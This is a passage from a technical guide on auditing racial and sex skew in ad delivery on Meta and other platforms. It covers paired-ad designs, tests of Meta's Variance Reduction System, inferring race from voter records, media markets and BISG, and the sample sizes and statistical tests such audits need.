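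The first ads were neutral. Each showed the college's campus or logo, and the headlines differed only in the college's name. The for-profit college's ad had a larger share of Black viewers in all six runs, and the gap was statistically significant in five. The next ads were realistic ones based on the colleges' own advertising, with a Black person's face for the for-profit college and a white person's for the public one. The gap was significant for all three pairs of these ads. In one run of each version, the share of Black viewers for Strayer, a for-profit college, exceeded that for Colorado State, a public one, by 7 percentage points with neutral ads and 11 with realistic ads.

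Neutral ads remove most of the advertiser's influence, so a gap is easier to attribute to the platform. Realistic ads are closer to what people see on Meta, but they make it hard to separate the effect of the college's choice of picture from Meta's response to it.

Another test used three colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment, each paired with a comparison college. Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry University's ad and 44% of the audience for Colorado State's. In all three pairs, the ad for the college that had faced scrutiny reached an audience with a larger share of Black users, and the difference was statistically significant in two.

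The study also shows how unstable the result can be when an auditor tests a single ad. In extra runs, the researchers used Florida and North Carolina to tell Black and white viewers apart, then swapped the states and repeated the test. The audience for one for-profit college's ad was 52% Black in the first version and 70% Black in the second. In each version, the researchers compared it with a public college's ad run under the same conditions.

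The colleges still differ in some ways. Black users may know a for-profit college's brand better, or have friends and relatives who went there. The researchers tried to limit these differences by avoiding elite colleges and drawing a random audience from a state with no special tie to the colleges, but they couldn't eliminate them. The result is strong evidence that Meta's system repeats an existing racial pattern, but weaker evidence of the cause.

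### The same ad with and without the fairness system

None of these pairs directly tests a promise to reduce skew. For that, the auditor needs to know how the ads would have been delivered if the company had done nothing. In their 2025 evaluation of VRS, Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice with the same content and budget, labeling one copy as a housing ad and leaving the other unlabeled. Meta applies VRS to housing ads, so the unlabeled copy shows delivery without it.

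The auditors couldn't use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label them and may reject an unlabeled copy. Instead they advertised education, insurance and financial services, along with products such as hair care and golf, which they expected to reach skewed audiences without Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS). An ad that already reaches a balanced audience would be a poor choice, since VRS would have little to correct.

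In the earlier audits, both ads in a pair targeted the same people and could compete with each other. That was acceptable because the auditor wanted to know which ad the platform favored for which viewers. Ali and colleagues also tried separate audiences and found equivalent skews. But if both ads in a pair are copies of the same ad, the competition would spoil the test.

Suppose both copies of a hair care ad target the same people and the ad is reaching too few men. VRS raises the labeled copy's value in auctions for men, so it starts to win auctions for men whom the unlabeled copy would otherwise have reached. The unlabeled copy's audience becomes more skewed than if it had run alone, which makes VRS appear more effective than it is. Platforms also try not to show one person several ads from the same advertiser in quick succession, so showing someone one copy can keep them from seeing the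 other.

Imana and colleagues therefore gave each copy its own audience, a random draw of 30,000 people with the same mix of race and sex. Rival advertisers may then happen to compete harder for one audience than for the other, a problem that paired ads had solved. Random selection makes a large difference in competition unlikely, and the researchers repeated every test on three sets of audiences. VRS reduced the racial gap in all 18 pairs in which they measured race, which chance differences in competition could hardly explain.

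The test measures the whole effect of the housing label, including any differences besides VRS in how Meta treats labeled ads. It can't show whether a remaining gap is justified, or how much skew real housing ads would have without VRS.

### Choosing a design

The right comparison depends on the question:

| Question | What differs between the ads | What the design leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cost of reaching a group affect who sees an ad? | Budget | Whether the platform also responds to content |
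| Does content affect who sees an ad? | Text, image or link | Whether interest or qualifications justify the gap |
| Is the gap larger than qualifications can explain? | Employer, for similar jobs | Whether the groups differ in their interest in each employer |
| Does the platform repeat a historical pattern? | Institution, for similar offers | Whether the groups know one institution better |
| Does a fairness system reduce skew? | Whether the system is on | Whether rivals competed equally for both audiences |

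The comparison with and without VRS fits Meta's housing commitment most closely because it measures the change that Meta promised. It also doesn't require the auditor to find two comparable employers or colleges, and it is fairly cheap. The 36 pairs in the main test had a combined budget of $1,440, compared with close to $5,000 for the 2021 job audit and more than $8,500 for the 2019 study. But it works only if an advertiser can turn VRS on and off.

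If a company promises that its system doesn't steer job ads by sex and offers no switch, a pair of job ads matched on qualifications is the better test. Matched pairs are harder to build because the auditor needs published figures on each employer's workforce. Imana and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had trouble finding job categories with documented differences that they could target.

Pairs of ads with very different content are the easiest to build and tend to produce the largest gaps, so they are useful for a first look at a platform that nobody has audited. A gap between lumberjack and nursing ads is a reason to run a more careful test, because the platform will have several ready explanations for it.

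### What newer audits add

The 2019 and 2021 findings about Facebook describe its system before VRS. An auditor who repeated those tests today would have to label the job and housing ads, so VRS would apply to both ads in each pair. Any remaining gap would be skew that VRS fails to remove. There is some reason to expect a gap for job ads, because the 2025 evaluation found that VRS corrected delivery much less under the employment and credit labels than under the housing label. VRS did not cover education ads when Imana and colleagues ran theirs, so the 2024 result describes Meta's ordinary delivery.

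Research on Google also finds uneven delivery, though the cause is less certain. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied Google Search ads that a US state agency ran for a website that helps people start businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. From April to November 2024 it ran two campaigns with identical settings, except that one asked Google to maximize clicks and the other to maximize conversions, meaning clicks on useful links within the website. Among viewers whom Google had labeled male or female, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second.

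In early 2025 Corpus and Koenecke tried to correct this by running separate campaigns for men and women with equal budgets. In the version that maximized clicks, men still received 52.2% of the impressions, probably because impressions among women cost more, the same kind of price difference that Lambrecht and Tucker described years earlier. Corpus and Koenecke studied a real campaign, not paired test ads, and they say they can't isolate the cause of the original skew.

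*From Scroll to Sale* (2026) examines how TikTok users' behavior and the price of their devices affect the ads they receive. This kind of viewer-side audit can show that two users see different ads, but it can't easily separate the platform's choices from the advertisers' because the researcher doesn't control the ads' targeting or budgets. Neither the TikTok study nor the Google study repeats the 2021 test with matched job ads, so it's unclear whether LinkedIn or Google would pass that test now.

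### Campaign settings that can spoil the comparison

Even a well-chosen pair of ads can give a misleading result if the two campaigns run under different settings. Google's two campaigns differed only in their objective, yet their results were more than 6 percentage points apart, a difference about as large as the gap between Strayer and Colorado State with neutral ads. An auditor who asked for clicks on one ad and conversions on the other could easily mistake the effect of the objective for the platform's response to the ads' content.

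The advertiser's choice of objective also affects who is responsible for a gap. In the 2021 job audit, the main Facebook runs used the "conversions" objective, which an employer would normally choose because it needs applicants. Facebook could argue that it had only found the people most likely to apply. Imana and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the "reach" objective, under which Facebook tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of the nine runs. The advertiser's objective may explain part of the skew, but a gap that remains under "reach" is much harder to blame on the advertiser.

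An ad's settings can change its appearance unexpectedly. When Ali and colleagues uploaded their nearly transparent images for an ad meant to bring traffic to a website, Facebook adjusted the contrast and made the pictures visible, which would have ruined the experiment. Under the "reach" objective the images stayed blank, which the researchers confirmed by showing the ads to themselves first. If a design depends on how the ads look, auditors should check them in the feed before relying on it.

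The ads need equal budgets because a larger budget can reach more expensive viewers. Google's automatic bidding can still spend more or less than the daily budget, so the auditor should record what each ad cost. In a test with and without VRS, a difference in cost per person reached may be one of the effects under study, so the auditor shouldn't adjust the budgets midway to remove it.

Both ads should also run during the same hours, since different people use a platform at different times of day. Platforms review ads before showing them and may approve one sooner, so scheduling both for the same time doesn't guarantee that they start together. If one ad starts at 9 a.m. and the other at 3 p.m., part of the difference in who sees them may come from who was online in the morning. In the education audit, Imana and colleagues launched each pair only after Meta had approved both ads, then collected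 delivery figures at least once an hour. Hourly figures let an auditor see whether one ad stopped early or spent its budget faster.

How long a test should run depends on what the auditor is testing. Facebook's response to an image appeared from the start of delivery, so Ali and colleagues typically stopped their ads after six hours. VRS took a few hours to have a visible effect, because it has to measure an ad's audience before correcting it. A six-hour test could therefore underestimate the effect of VRS, and Imana and colleagues ran theirs for 24 hours.

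Repeating a test on the same people causes another problem, because the platform may have learned from the first run who clicks on this kind of ad and may use that in the second. The 2021 and 2024 audits generally used a new but equivalent audience for each repetition. In 2021, the researchers also ran ads for different job categories at different times so that the driver ads didn't compete with the sales ads.

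Platforms offer advertisers a split-test tool, which Meta calls an A/B test. The tool divides the target audience at random and makes each half eligible to see only one version of the ad, so the two versions do not compete with each other in the auction. But the tool randomizes only eligibility, and within each half the platform still uses its usual auction and predictions about the ad's content to choose who sees the ad.

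Suppose an employer uses a split test to compare two pictures in a job ad, and the first gets twice as many clicks. This doesn't prove that people prefer the first picture, because the platform may have shown it mostly to women and the second mostly to men, and women may have clicked more on both. The invisible images in the 2019 study show that a picture can change who sees an ad even when no viewer can see the picture. An auditor can use a split test to create two comparable halves of an audience and then measure who saw each ad, but shouldn't treat the viewers of the two ads as random samples of the same population.

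## Building the audience and finding out who saw the ad

Meta gives advertisers a breakdown of each ad's viewers by gender, age and location, but not by race. An auditor can therefore read delivery by gender from the account. To test delivery by race, the auditor has to build the audience so that a viewer's location indicates their race.

### Reading race from place

The workaround relies on two features of Meta's ad system. The first is the custom audience, for which the advertiser uploads a list of named people with details such as email and home addresses, and Meta matches them to accounts. The second is the breakdown of an ad's delivery by media market, an area such as Charlotte or Raleigh-Durham defined by its local television stations. The auditor also needs a list of people whose race is known, which North Carolina's public voter records provide, along with each voter's sex and address.

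Ali and colleagues used this approach in 2019. In their education audit, Imana and colleagues carried it out in five steps:

1. Split the media markets that cover North Carolina into two groups. The first had Raleigh-Durham, Wilmington, Greenville-Spartanburg and Norfolk-Portsmouth. The second had Charlotte, Greensboro and Greenville-New Bern.
2. Draw 15,000 Black voters at random from the first group of markets and 15,000 white voters from the second.
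3. Upload all 30,000 people as one custom audience and aim both ads of a pair at it.
4. Collect the number of people reached in each market. Count everyone in the first group of markets as Black and everyone in the second as white.
5. Discard viewers in any other market, such as people who were traveling.

The partial report they reproduce lists how many people the ad reached in each area. The first group of areas had 1,146 viewers, with 712 in Raleigh-Durham, 256 in Greenville-Spartanburg and 178 in Wilmington. The second had 1,177, with 562 in Charlotte, 386 in Greensboro and 229 in Greenville-New Bern. If the Black voters came from the first group, 49.3% of all these viewers were Black. The auditor calculates the same percentage for the other ad in the pair and compares the two.

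The method doesn't require the auditor to tell Meta anyone's race or to learn which individuals saw the ad. The voter records are public, although the voters never agreed to this use of them. The first group of markets has about 697,000 Black voters on file, enough for 46 separate audiences of 15,000, so an auditor can repeat the test with new people each time.

Some errors remain even with accurate records. A Black voter from Raleigh who spends the day in Charlotte, or who has moved there since registering, will count as white.

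### The reversed audience

In an audience like this, race and place coincide completely, so anything that affects one group of markets more than the other looks like an effect of race. If more people happen to be online in Charlotte that day, the ad will seem to favor white users. Paired ads correct for this because both ads gain equally in Charlotte, but they don't help when place affects the two ads differently. For example, a college with many graduates around Charlotte might attract more interest there from people of every race, and this would appear in the audit as a racial gap.

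Auditors can separate the effect of race from the effect of location by running the same pair of ads again with a reversed audience, taking the Black voters from the second group of markets and the white voters from the first. A racial gap in delivery will reverse if it comes from location but not if it comes from race.

Suppose the first ad's share of Black viewers exceeds the second's by 11 percentage points in the original audience and by 3 points in the reversed one. If the effects of race and place simply add up, the effect of race is the average, 7 points, and place added 4 points in the original audience and subtracted 4 in the reversed one. If the two differences were instead +4 and −4 points, the average would be zero and the whole gap would come from place.

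Location can greatly affect results, as shown by the large swing between Florida and North Carolina in the education audit's extra runs. Imana and colleagues suspect that people in the two states use the platform differently, though only Meta has the data to confirm it. Media markets within one state gave somewhat steadier results, which is a good reason to use them instead.

Reversing every audience doubles the cost of an audit. In their 2025 evaluation of VRS, Imana and colleagues left this step out to save money, and because reversed audiences had given similar results before. The omission is less risky in that design, since the two ads in each pair had identical content. It still leaves two problems:

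- Some of the skew that they measured without VRS may have been regional. If golf is more popular around Charlotte, a golf ad will do well there whatever the viewers' race. Repeating the test on three random samples doesn't help if Black and white voters come from the same markets each time.
- VRS may have had an easier task than usual. It learns from summaries of people's past activity, and these may contain traces of where people live. In this audience, moving impressions from one market to another also moves them from one race to the other. In an ordinary housing ad's audience, Black and white users live in the same market, so that shortcut would not work.

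Reversing the audience would expose the first problem but not the second, because race and place still coincide after the swap. VRS reduced the racial gap in all 18 pairs. This is strong evidence that it works on audiences like these, and somewhat weaker evidence that it works on ordinary housing ads.

### When a balanced list becomes an unbalanced audience

Meta can show an ad only to the people on an uploaded list whose accounts it finds, and the proportion it finds varies by group. For the VRS evaluation, Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. To estimate how many people in each group Meta had matched, they also uploaded each group separately and took the midpoint of the size range Meta reported. On average, the matched audiences were 43% Black and 57% white, and 45% male and 55% female.

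Unequal match rates can easily unbalance an audience. If Meta finds accounts for 45% of 15,000 Black voters and 60% of 15,000 white voters, the audience has 6,750 Black and 9,000 white members, so it is 43% Black.

The imbalance in the audience does little harm when both ads in a pair go to that audience, because it affects both and the auditor looks only at the difference between them. It is a serious problem for an auditor who compares a single ad with an assumed even split. An ad that reaches this audience in exact proportion will have 43% Black viewers. Its variance from 50% is 7%, which is above the settlement's stricter threshold even though the platform did nothing to skew delivery.

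An auditor can measure the match rates first and adjust the list to offset the difference. At the rates above, uploading 17,100 Black and 12,900 white voters would give about 7,700 matched accounts of each race. Meta's eligible ratio might still be uneven, because it is weighted by impressions.

### Whether the method still works

The audits described here relied on media markets drawn by the ratings company Nielsen, which Meta no longer uses. Meta's *Transitioning to Comscore Markets for automotive model ads* (2026) set June 22, 2026 as the date for replacing Nielsen's areas with those of its rival Comscore. The notice is addressed to car advertisers, but the change affects all targeting and reporting on Meta, according to *Meta*, a help page from the marketing data company Funnel. In July, *Meta Ads* (2026), a product update from the reporting service NinjaCat, confirmed that the Nielsen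 breakdown returned no data and that a Comscore one was available.

Auditors can therefore still use the workaround, but with new boundaries. The trade publication Social Media Today describes the two systems as fairly similar, since both divide the United States into 210 areas based on local television markets. But Funnel warns its customers that the change does more than rename the field. An auditor has to assign voters to Comscore's markets, because lists built on Nielsen's boundaries could put some voters in the wrong group and so count them as the wrong race. Leaving out voters who live near the border between the two groups would reduce this risk.

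The method also depends on Meta accepting uploaded lists. Meta accepted them for the 2025 evaluation of VRS, even for ads labeled as housing. Because Meta can change its tools at any time, an auditor should first upload a small list and run a cheap ad to check that Meta matches the list and reports the ad's reach by market.

### Estimating race where no record states it

Only a few US states publish voter records that include race. Elsewhere, an auditor can get names and addresses but has to estimate race from them, usually with BISG (Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding), the method that Meta uses. BISG starts with the racial makeup of everyone who has a given surname, taken from census data, and then adjusts for where the person lives:

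probability of a race, given surname and place ∝ share of people with that surname who are of that race × share of that race's population who live in that place

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. Someone with that surname lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the person is Black is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 67%.

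Meta's cutoff is 50%, so it would count this person as Black. With a cutoff of 70%, the person would belong to no group.

Meta uses BISG to estimate the race of people who have already seen an ad, whereas an outside auditor uses it to estimate the race of people on a list before uploading the list. The auditor then follows the same method as with North Carolina's records, taking people labeled Black from one group of markets and people labeled white from the other. The auditor can't use BISG's probabilities directly, because each person has to go into one half of the audience or the other, and Meta returns only totals.

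### How wrong labels hide skew

Suppose BISG mislabels 10% of each group. An auditor uploads 15,000 people labeled Black, of whom 13,500 are Black and 1,500 are white, and 15,000 people labeled white, with the opposite mix. The platform shows an ad to 12% of the Black people and 8% of the white people, so its true audience is 60% Black. The labels give a different result:

- Viewers labeled Black: 13,500 × 12% + 1,500 × 8% = 1,740
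- Viewers labeled white: 1,500 × 12% + 13,500 × 8% = 1,260

If 10% of each group is mislabeled as the other, an audience that is actually 60% Black appears to be 58% Black. Compared with a neutral ad whose audience is 50% Black, the measured gap is 8 percentage points instead of the true 10. In general, when the same share of both groups is mislabeled, the gap shrinks by twice that share, here 20%.

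Smaller gaps are harder to tell from chance, and the number of viewers an audit needs rises with the inverse square of the gap. If the gap shrinks to 80% of its original size, the audit needs 1 ÷ 0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as many viewers.

| Share of each group mislabeled | Remaining size of the gap | Extra viewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 23% |
| 10% | 80% | 56% |
| 20% | 60% | 178% |
| 30% | 40% | 525% |

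Real error rates can be much higher than 10%. In their 2025 paper on estimated race, Imana and colleagues applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they could check. With a 50% cutoff, 47% of the people it labeled Black were white and another 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labeled white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups. The error rate was higher among people labeled Black partly because North Carolina has about three white voters for every Black voter, so even if BISG mislabels a fairly small share of white voters as Black, they make up a large part of that group.

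They calculated how these rates would affect a typical audit. The auditor targets two ads at 30,000 people, believing that half are Black, and each ad reaches about 6.5% of them. The platform delivers the second ad evenly but skews the first against Black users. With correct information on race, the first ad's audience is 7 percentage points less Black than the second's. With BISG labels, the measured gap is 2 points. The test statistic, which compares the gap with the variation expected from chance, falls from 4.07 to 1.39. Significance requires more than 1.64, so the auditor would find no significant skew. Restoring the original strength of evidence would take more than eight times as many viewers.

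Imana and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, wrong race labels can hide skew but can't create it. If the platform treats Black and white users alike, it doesn't matter how many of each group are under a given label, and both ads get the same result.

The proof assumes that the platform responds to people's true race and that labeling errors are otherwise unrelated to delivery. The second assumption is doubtful because BISG is more likely to recognize Black people who live in mostly Black neighborhoods than those who live in mostly white ones. If a platform steers an ad by neighborhood, the delivery gap between the labeled groups could be larger than the gap between the actual racial groups. In a study of Uber users that Imana and colleagues cite, Rieke and colleagues found that using estimated race could make a disparity look smaller or larger than it was, though it might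 still show which group was worse off.

The same problem may affect Meta's own figures. If wrong labels shrink variance to 80% of its true size, an ad with a true variance of 12% will measure 9.6% and fall within the 10% limit. Imana and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, because Meta compares each ad with its eligible audience, not with a second ad. But they note that it is unclear from Meta's description of VRS whether the system accounts for labeling errors.

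### Correcting for the errors

Imana and colleagues propose a correction that needs no data from Meta beyond the totals it reports. The auditor first measures BISG's error rates on people whose race is known. At the North Carolina rates, the 15,000 people labeled Black include 7,466 who are Black and 7,534 who are not, and the 15,000 labeled white include 2,156 who are Black and 12,844 who are not.

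After the ad runs, Meta's report shows 976 viewers labeled Black and 1,065 labeled white. If x is the proportion of Black people who saw the ad and y is the proportion of everyone else, then:

7,466x + 7,534y = 976

2,156x + 12,844y = 1,065

The solution is x ≈ 5.7% and y ≈ 7.3%, the rates at which Black and white people in the audience saw the ad. Applying these rates to the true numbers of Black and white people in the audience gives about 544 Black and 1,429 white viewers, so 28% of viewers were Black. The same calculation for the neutral ad gives 33%, because the list that seemed evenly split was only about a third Black. The corrected gap between the two ads is 5.5 percentage points, up from a measured gap of 2, and the test statistic rises to 3.73.

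They then simulated ads with many levels of skew. This table shows the true gaps, in percentage points, that an auditor would detect with correct data on race but miss with uncorrected BISG labels.

| People targeted | 50% cutoff | 70% cutoff | 90% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.5 to 13.5 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 4.5 to 6.5 |
| 30,000 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 to 5 | 2.5 to 4 |
| 60,000 | 1.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
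| 150,000 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Larger audiences and higher cutoffs both help. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 70% reduced the share of white people among those labeled Black from 47% to 38%. But a higher cutoff excludes everyone whose race can be inferred less confidently from their name and address, so the auditor needs a longer list to start with.

In the simulations, the corrected test detected gaps that the uncorrected labels had missed. This result overstates the benefit of the correction, which can't add evidence that the ads didn't collect. If the platform is neutral, the uncorrected totals should show no gap apart from chance, so they already provide a fair test for skew. The correction makes the gap in those totals look larger, and the test then treats the corrected numbers as if the auditor had counted them directly.

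In the example, this multiplies the test statistic by about 2.7. An uncorrected result of only 0.6 would then pass the 1.64 mark. Chance alone produces a result that large about 27% of the time, so an auditor who relied on the corrected test could accuse a neutral platform of skew far more often than the intended 5%. Imana and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that their method models only the expected error and ignores uncertainty in the error rates.

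The correction is still useful for estimating the size of a gap. To decide whether a gap exists, the auditor should test the uncorrected totals and pay for enough viewers to make up for the errors.

Another weakness is that an auditor can measure the error rates only where records state people's race, which is where BISG is least needed. Using North Carolina's rates in Ohio, for example, assumes that surnames and neighborhoods indicate race equally well in both states. Imana and colleagues advise measuring the rates again for each location. They have not yet tried the correction on real ads.

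### Groups that outsiders can't yet measure

Even for race, these audits compare only two groups. Meta's settlement also covers Hispanic users, but Imana and colleagues evaluated VRS only for Black and white users, because those groups were best represented in the voter records. The correction for labeling errors also handles two groups at a time and puts everyone else into a single category.

The Fair Housing Act also forbids discrimination by religion, disability and national origin. Meta's breakdowns don't cover these traits, and North Carolina's voter records can't make up for that. Names may hint at religion or national origin, but a name and address reveal almost nothing about disability. To measure the errors of any method of estimating these traits, an auditor would need to test it on people whose traits are known. Voter records also omit immigrants who aren't citizens, which is a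 particular problem for studying national origin.

Other ways of learning who people are have drawbacks. Meta and LinkedIn have asked some users to describe themselves, but they don't share the answers with outside auditors. Researchers have also recruited volunteers, but they do this less often because voter records are cheaper and easier to get.

Auditors can study combinations of traits to some extent. An auditor could compare delivery to Black and white women by uploading only women, taking Black women from one group of markets and white women from the other. Each further combination needs its own audience and ads, and the audits discussed here reported race and sex separately.

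Outside the United States, an auditor would need another source of data on race and another set of places to use as a proxy for it. North Carolina's voter records and the 210 American media markets are no use for an audit in Canada, where VRS also operates. In the European Union, data protection law may treat an estimate of someone's race as personal data that requires their consent.

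## How many ads and viewers an audit needs

Even a platform that ignored sex and race completely would almost never show two ads to exactly the same mix of people, because the audiences would differ by chance. An auditor therefore has to work out how large a gap chance could produce before buying the ads, because an audit with too few viewers will probably miss a real skew.

### The test for one pair

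Imana and colleagues used the same test in their job and education audits. To test for skew by sex, the auditor divides the number of women who saw each ad by the number of women and men who saw it. This gives two shares, s₁ and s₂, based on n₁ and n₂ viewers. Then:

gap: D = s₁ − s₂

pooled share: s = women counted for both ads ÷ all viewers counted for both ads

standard error: SE = √[s × (1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

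test statistic: Z = D ÷ SE

The standard error is the typical gap that chance produces between two ads when the platform treats them alike. Z is the observed gap divided by the standard error.

The 2021 job audit published the counts for one audience on LinkedIn. Among impressions with a usable location, the Domino's delivery-driver ad had 241 from men and 233 from women, and the Instacart ad had 194 from men and 232 from women. The calculation runs as follows:

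1. Women's share was 232 ÷ 426 = 54.5% for Instacart and 233 ÷ 474 = 49.2% for Domino's.
2. The gap is 5.3 percentage points.
3. The pooled share is 465 ÷ 900 = 51.7%.
4. The standard error is √[0.517 × 0.483 × (1/426 + 1/474)] = 0.033, or 3.3 points.
5. Z is 5.3 ÷ 3.3, or 1.59 before rounding.

On a neutral platform, Z exceeds 1.64 in one run out of 20, and falls above 1.96 or below -1.96 equally often. The lower cutoff suits an auditor who predicted the direction of the skew beforehand, as Imana and colleagues did for the education ads. They used 1.96 for the job ads. The delivery-driver gap is not statistically significant at either cutoff.

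The result is the opposite for the DeVry and Colorado State ads in the education audit, whose audiences were 52% and 44% Black. Every ad in that audit had at least 1,500 viewers. With 1,500 viewers per ad, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points and Z is 4.4.

### Viewers and money

Statistical power is the chance that an audit detects a skew of a given size if the skew exists. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brand recommendations of language models, gives 80% as the typical target.

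Z varies from run to run around the true gap divided by the standard error, with a standard deviation of 1. If the true gap is exactly 1.64 standard errors, Z lands above the cutoff only half the time. To land above it 80% of the time, the true gap has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.49 in all. When both shares are near one half and each ad has n viewers, the standard error is √(0.5 ÷ n). Setting the gap equal to 2.49 standard errors and solving for n gives:

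viewers per ad = 0.5 × 2.49² ÷ D² ≈ 3.1 ÷ D²

Halving the gap quadruples the number of viewers needed. When the shares are far from one half, the auditor replaces 0.5 with s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂), which lowers that number. If about 90% of each audience are men, the audit needs roughly a third as many viewers as it would if the shares were one half.

Published audits give a rough price for each viewer:

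- In the education audit, $50 on Meta bought at least 1,500 different people, so each cost at most 3.3 cents.
- In the evaluation of VRS, Imana and colleagues spent $20 per ad and got about 1,500 impressions on average, or 1.3 cents each. The cost per person was higher if some people saw the ad more than once.
- On LinkedIn in 2021, two $50 ads bought the 900 usable impressions in the worked example. If LinkedIn spent both budgets in full, each usable impression cost about 11 cents.

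| True gap | Viewers per ad | Cost of one pair on Meta | Cost of one pair on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 310 | $8 to $21 | $70 |
| 5 points | 1,240 | $33 to $83 | $280 |
| 2 points | 7,700 | $205 to $515 | $1,700 |
| 1 point | 30,900 | $820 to $2,060 | $6,900 |

Auditing LinkedIn is expensive partly because it hides a viewer's location when two or fewer people in a county saw the ad. The 2021 audit's audience was spread over all of North Carolina's counties, so many of the paid impressions were unusable. Building the audience from fewer, more populous counties would probably waste fewer impressions.

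These prices come from 2021 to 2025, and auction prices change, so a new auditor should run a cheap trial ad first. Imana and colleagues have published the delivery data from all three audits, which helps with planning. Repeating a pair of ads on several audiences multiplies the cost. An earlier audit of political ads on Facebook cost up to $13,000. Imana and colleagues suggest that platforms could offer auditors a discount, but note that ordinary advertisers might pose as auditors to get it.

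The audit also needs a long enough list of people to target. At the 6.5% delivery rate that Imana and colleagues assumed in their simulations, reaching 7,700 viewers requires an audience of about 118,000. On LinkedIn, only about 12% of the uploaded names matched an account, so the 2021 audit uploaded 800,000 to 950,000 names at a time. Spending a large budget on a short list mostly buys repeat showings to the same people. If the auditor has to estimate race from names and addresses, the audit needs more viewers to make up for errors in those estimates.

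An auditor with $500 can buy one pair of large ads or five pairs of smaller ones, each shown to a fresh audience. Both options reach about the same number of viewers, but with five pairs the auditor can also see how much the gap varies between days and audiences. Five smaller pairs are usually better, as long as each ad runs long enough for the system under test to take effect.

### Repeated impressions

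The test assumes that observations are independent. Impressions violate this assumption because a woman who sees an ad three times is counted as three women.

An ad shown three times to each of 500 people has 1,500 impressions but gives the auditor only 500 independent observations. Treating all 1,500 as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √3. If both ads in a pair are delivered this way, an auditor who makes this mistake will get a Z above 1.64 on a neutral platform about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

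When some people see an ad more often than others, the loss is greater. If mᵢ is the number of times person i saw the ad, then:

effective sample size = (sum of mᵢ)² ÷ (sum of mᵢ²)

In the earlier example, where 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the 200 impressions have an effective sample size of about 4. *The Dice Roll Method* describes the same problem in audits of language models, where repeated queries to one model yield an effective sample smaller than the number of queries.

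Auditors can avoid counting repeat views by counting unique viewers, which Meta reports as reach. Imana and colleagues did this for the education ads, but their 2021 job audit counted impressions, so its LinkedIn result of 1.59 may be too high. The main Facebook results still hold because the sales ads had a Z of 11 or more. Each viewer would have had to see the ads more than 30 times for repetition alone to explain a value that large.

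Meta's settlement defines variance by impressions, so an auditor testing that promise has to calculate the gap from impressions. The number of people reached is still the right guide to uncertainty, though it can make results look more precise than they are, because the effective sample size is never larger than the number of viewers. Meta doesn't report how often each person saw an ad, so an auditor can't calculate the effective size exactly. An auditor can instead estimate the uncertainty by running the ad on several fresh audiences and measuring how much the results differ.

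Two other kinds of dependence remain after switching to reach. Some people see both ads in a pair, which makes the two shares move together and the test slightly too cautious. Imana and colleagues used large audiences to keep this overlap small. The second kind is harder to remove. If the first few people who click happen to be men, the platform may show the ad to more people like them, so a chance event early in the run affects hundreds of later viewers. Repeating the test on new audiences is the best protection against this too.

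### Why a neutral ad has a positive variance

The settlement's variance is an absolute gap, so a chance surplus of men and a chance surplus of women both count as skew. With two groups, the formula reduces to the distance between the eligible ratio and the delivery ratio for either group. If the eligible ratio e is known, the platform is neutral and the n impressions are independent, the average variance is:

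average variance from chance ≈ 0.8 × √[e × (1 − e) ÷ n]

If the eligible audience is evenly split, chance alone moves an ad's actual audience away from that split by an average of 2.3 percentage points at 300 impressions and 1 point at 1,500. About 8% of perfectly neutral ads with 300 impressions would exceed the settlement's stricter threshold of 5% by chance, compared with about 0.2% of those with 1,000. This is another reason to set looser targets for small ads.

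Race has more groups, so chance produces more variance. In an audience that is 55% White, 20% Hispanic, 15% African American and 10% Other, a neutral ad has an average variance of 3.6 points at 300 impressions and 1.6 points at 1,500.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that many common measures of how unequally a model performs across groups are also biased upward, especially when some groups are small. The bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, produces intervals with the same bias. An auditor who bootstraps the variance of a single ad can therefore get an interval that misses the true value.

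*Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), a set of workshop slides, corrects measures based on squared differences by subtracting the average squared standard error and setting any negative result to zero. This correction doesn't directly fit the settlement's measure, which uses absolute differences.

An outside auditor can do better by keeping the sign of each gap. Ten neutral ads with 300 impressions each will have an average variance of around 2.3 points, and running a hundred more ads won't reduce it. But if the auditor records a surplus of men as positive and a surplus of women as negative, the gaps largely cancel, and the average of ten is typically within a point of zero. With more than two groups, the auditor can average each group's delivery ratio across the repeated runs and then calculate variance once.

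The bias is largest when the true skew is small. At 300 impressions, a true skew of 2 points measures 2.8 on average, while a true skew of 10 points measures about 10. Similarly, Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that Meta expects its privacy noise to raise variance most when the underlying gap is small. This bias makes a before-and-after comparison understate an improvement. A system that cuts a 10-point skew to zero will appear, on average, to cut it to 2.3.

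Sample size can also distort comparisons between ads. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) warns that common fairness metrics can shift with sample size, exaggerating or hiding disparities. An auditor who compared the variance of a $20 ad with that of a $500 ad would tend to find the cheaper ad more skewed even if the platform treated both neutrally.

All these figures are for an auditor who knows the eligible ratio. Any error in an outsider's estimate of the ratio affects every ad measured against it. Paired ads avoid this problem.

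### Many pairs and many tests

If an auditor tests six pairs of ads on a neutral platform at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. With 36 pairs it is 84%. An auditor who runs 36 pairs and reports only the most skewed one will therefore usually report a significant skew even when the platform is neutral.

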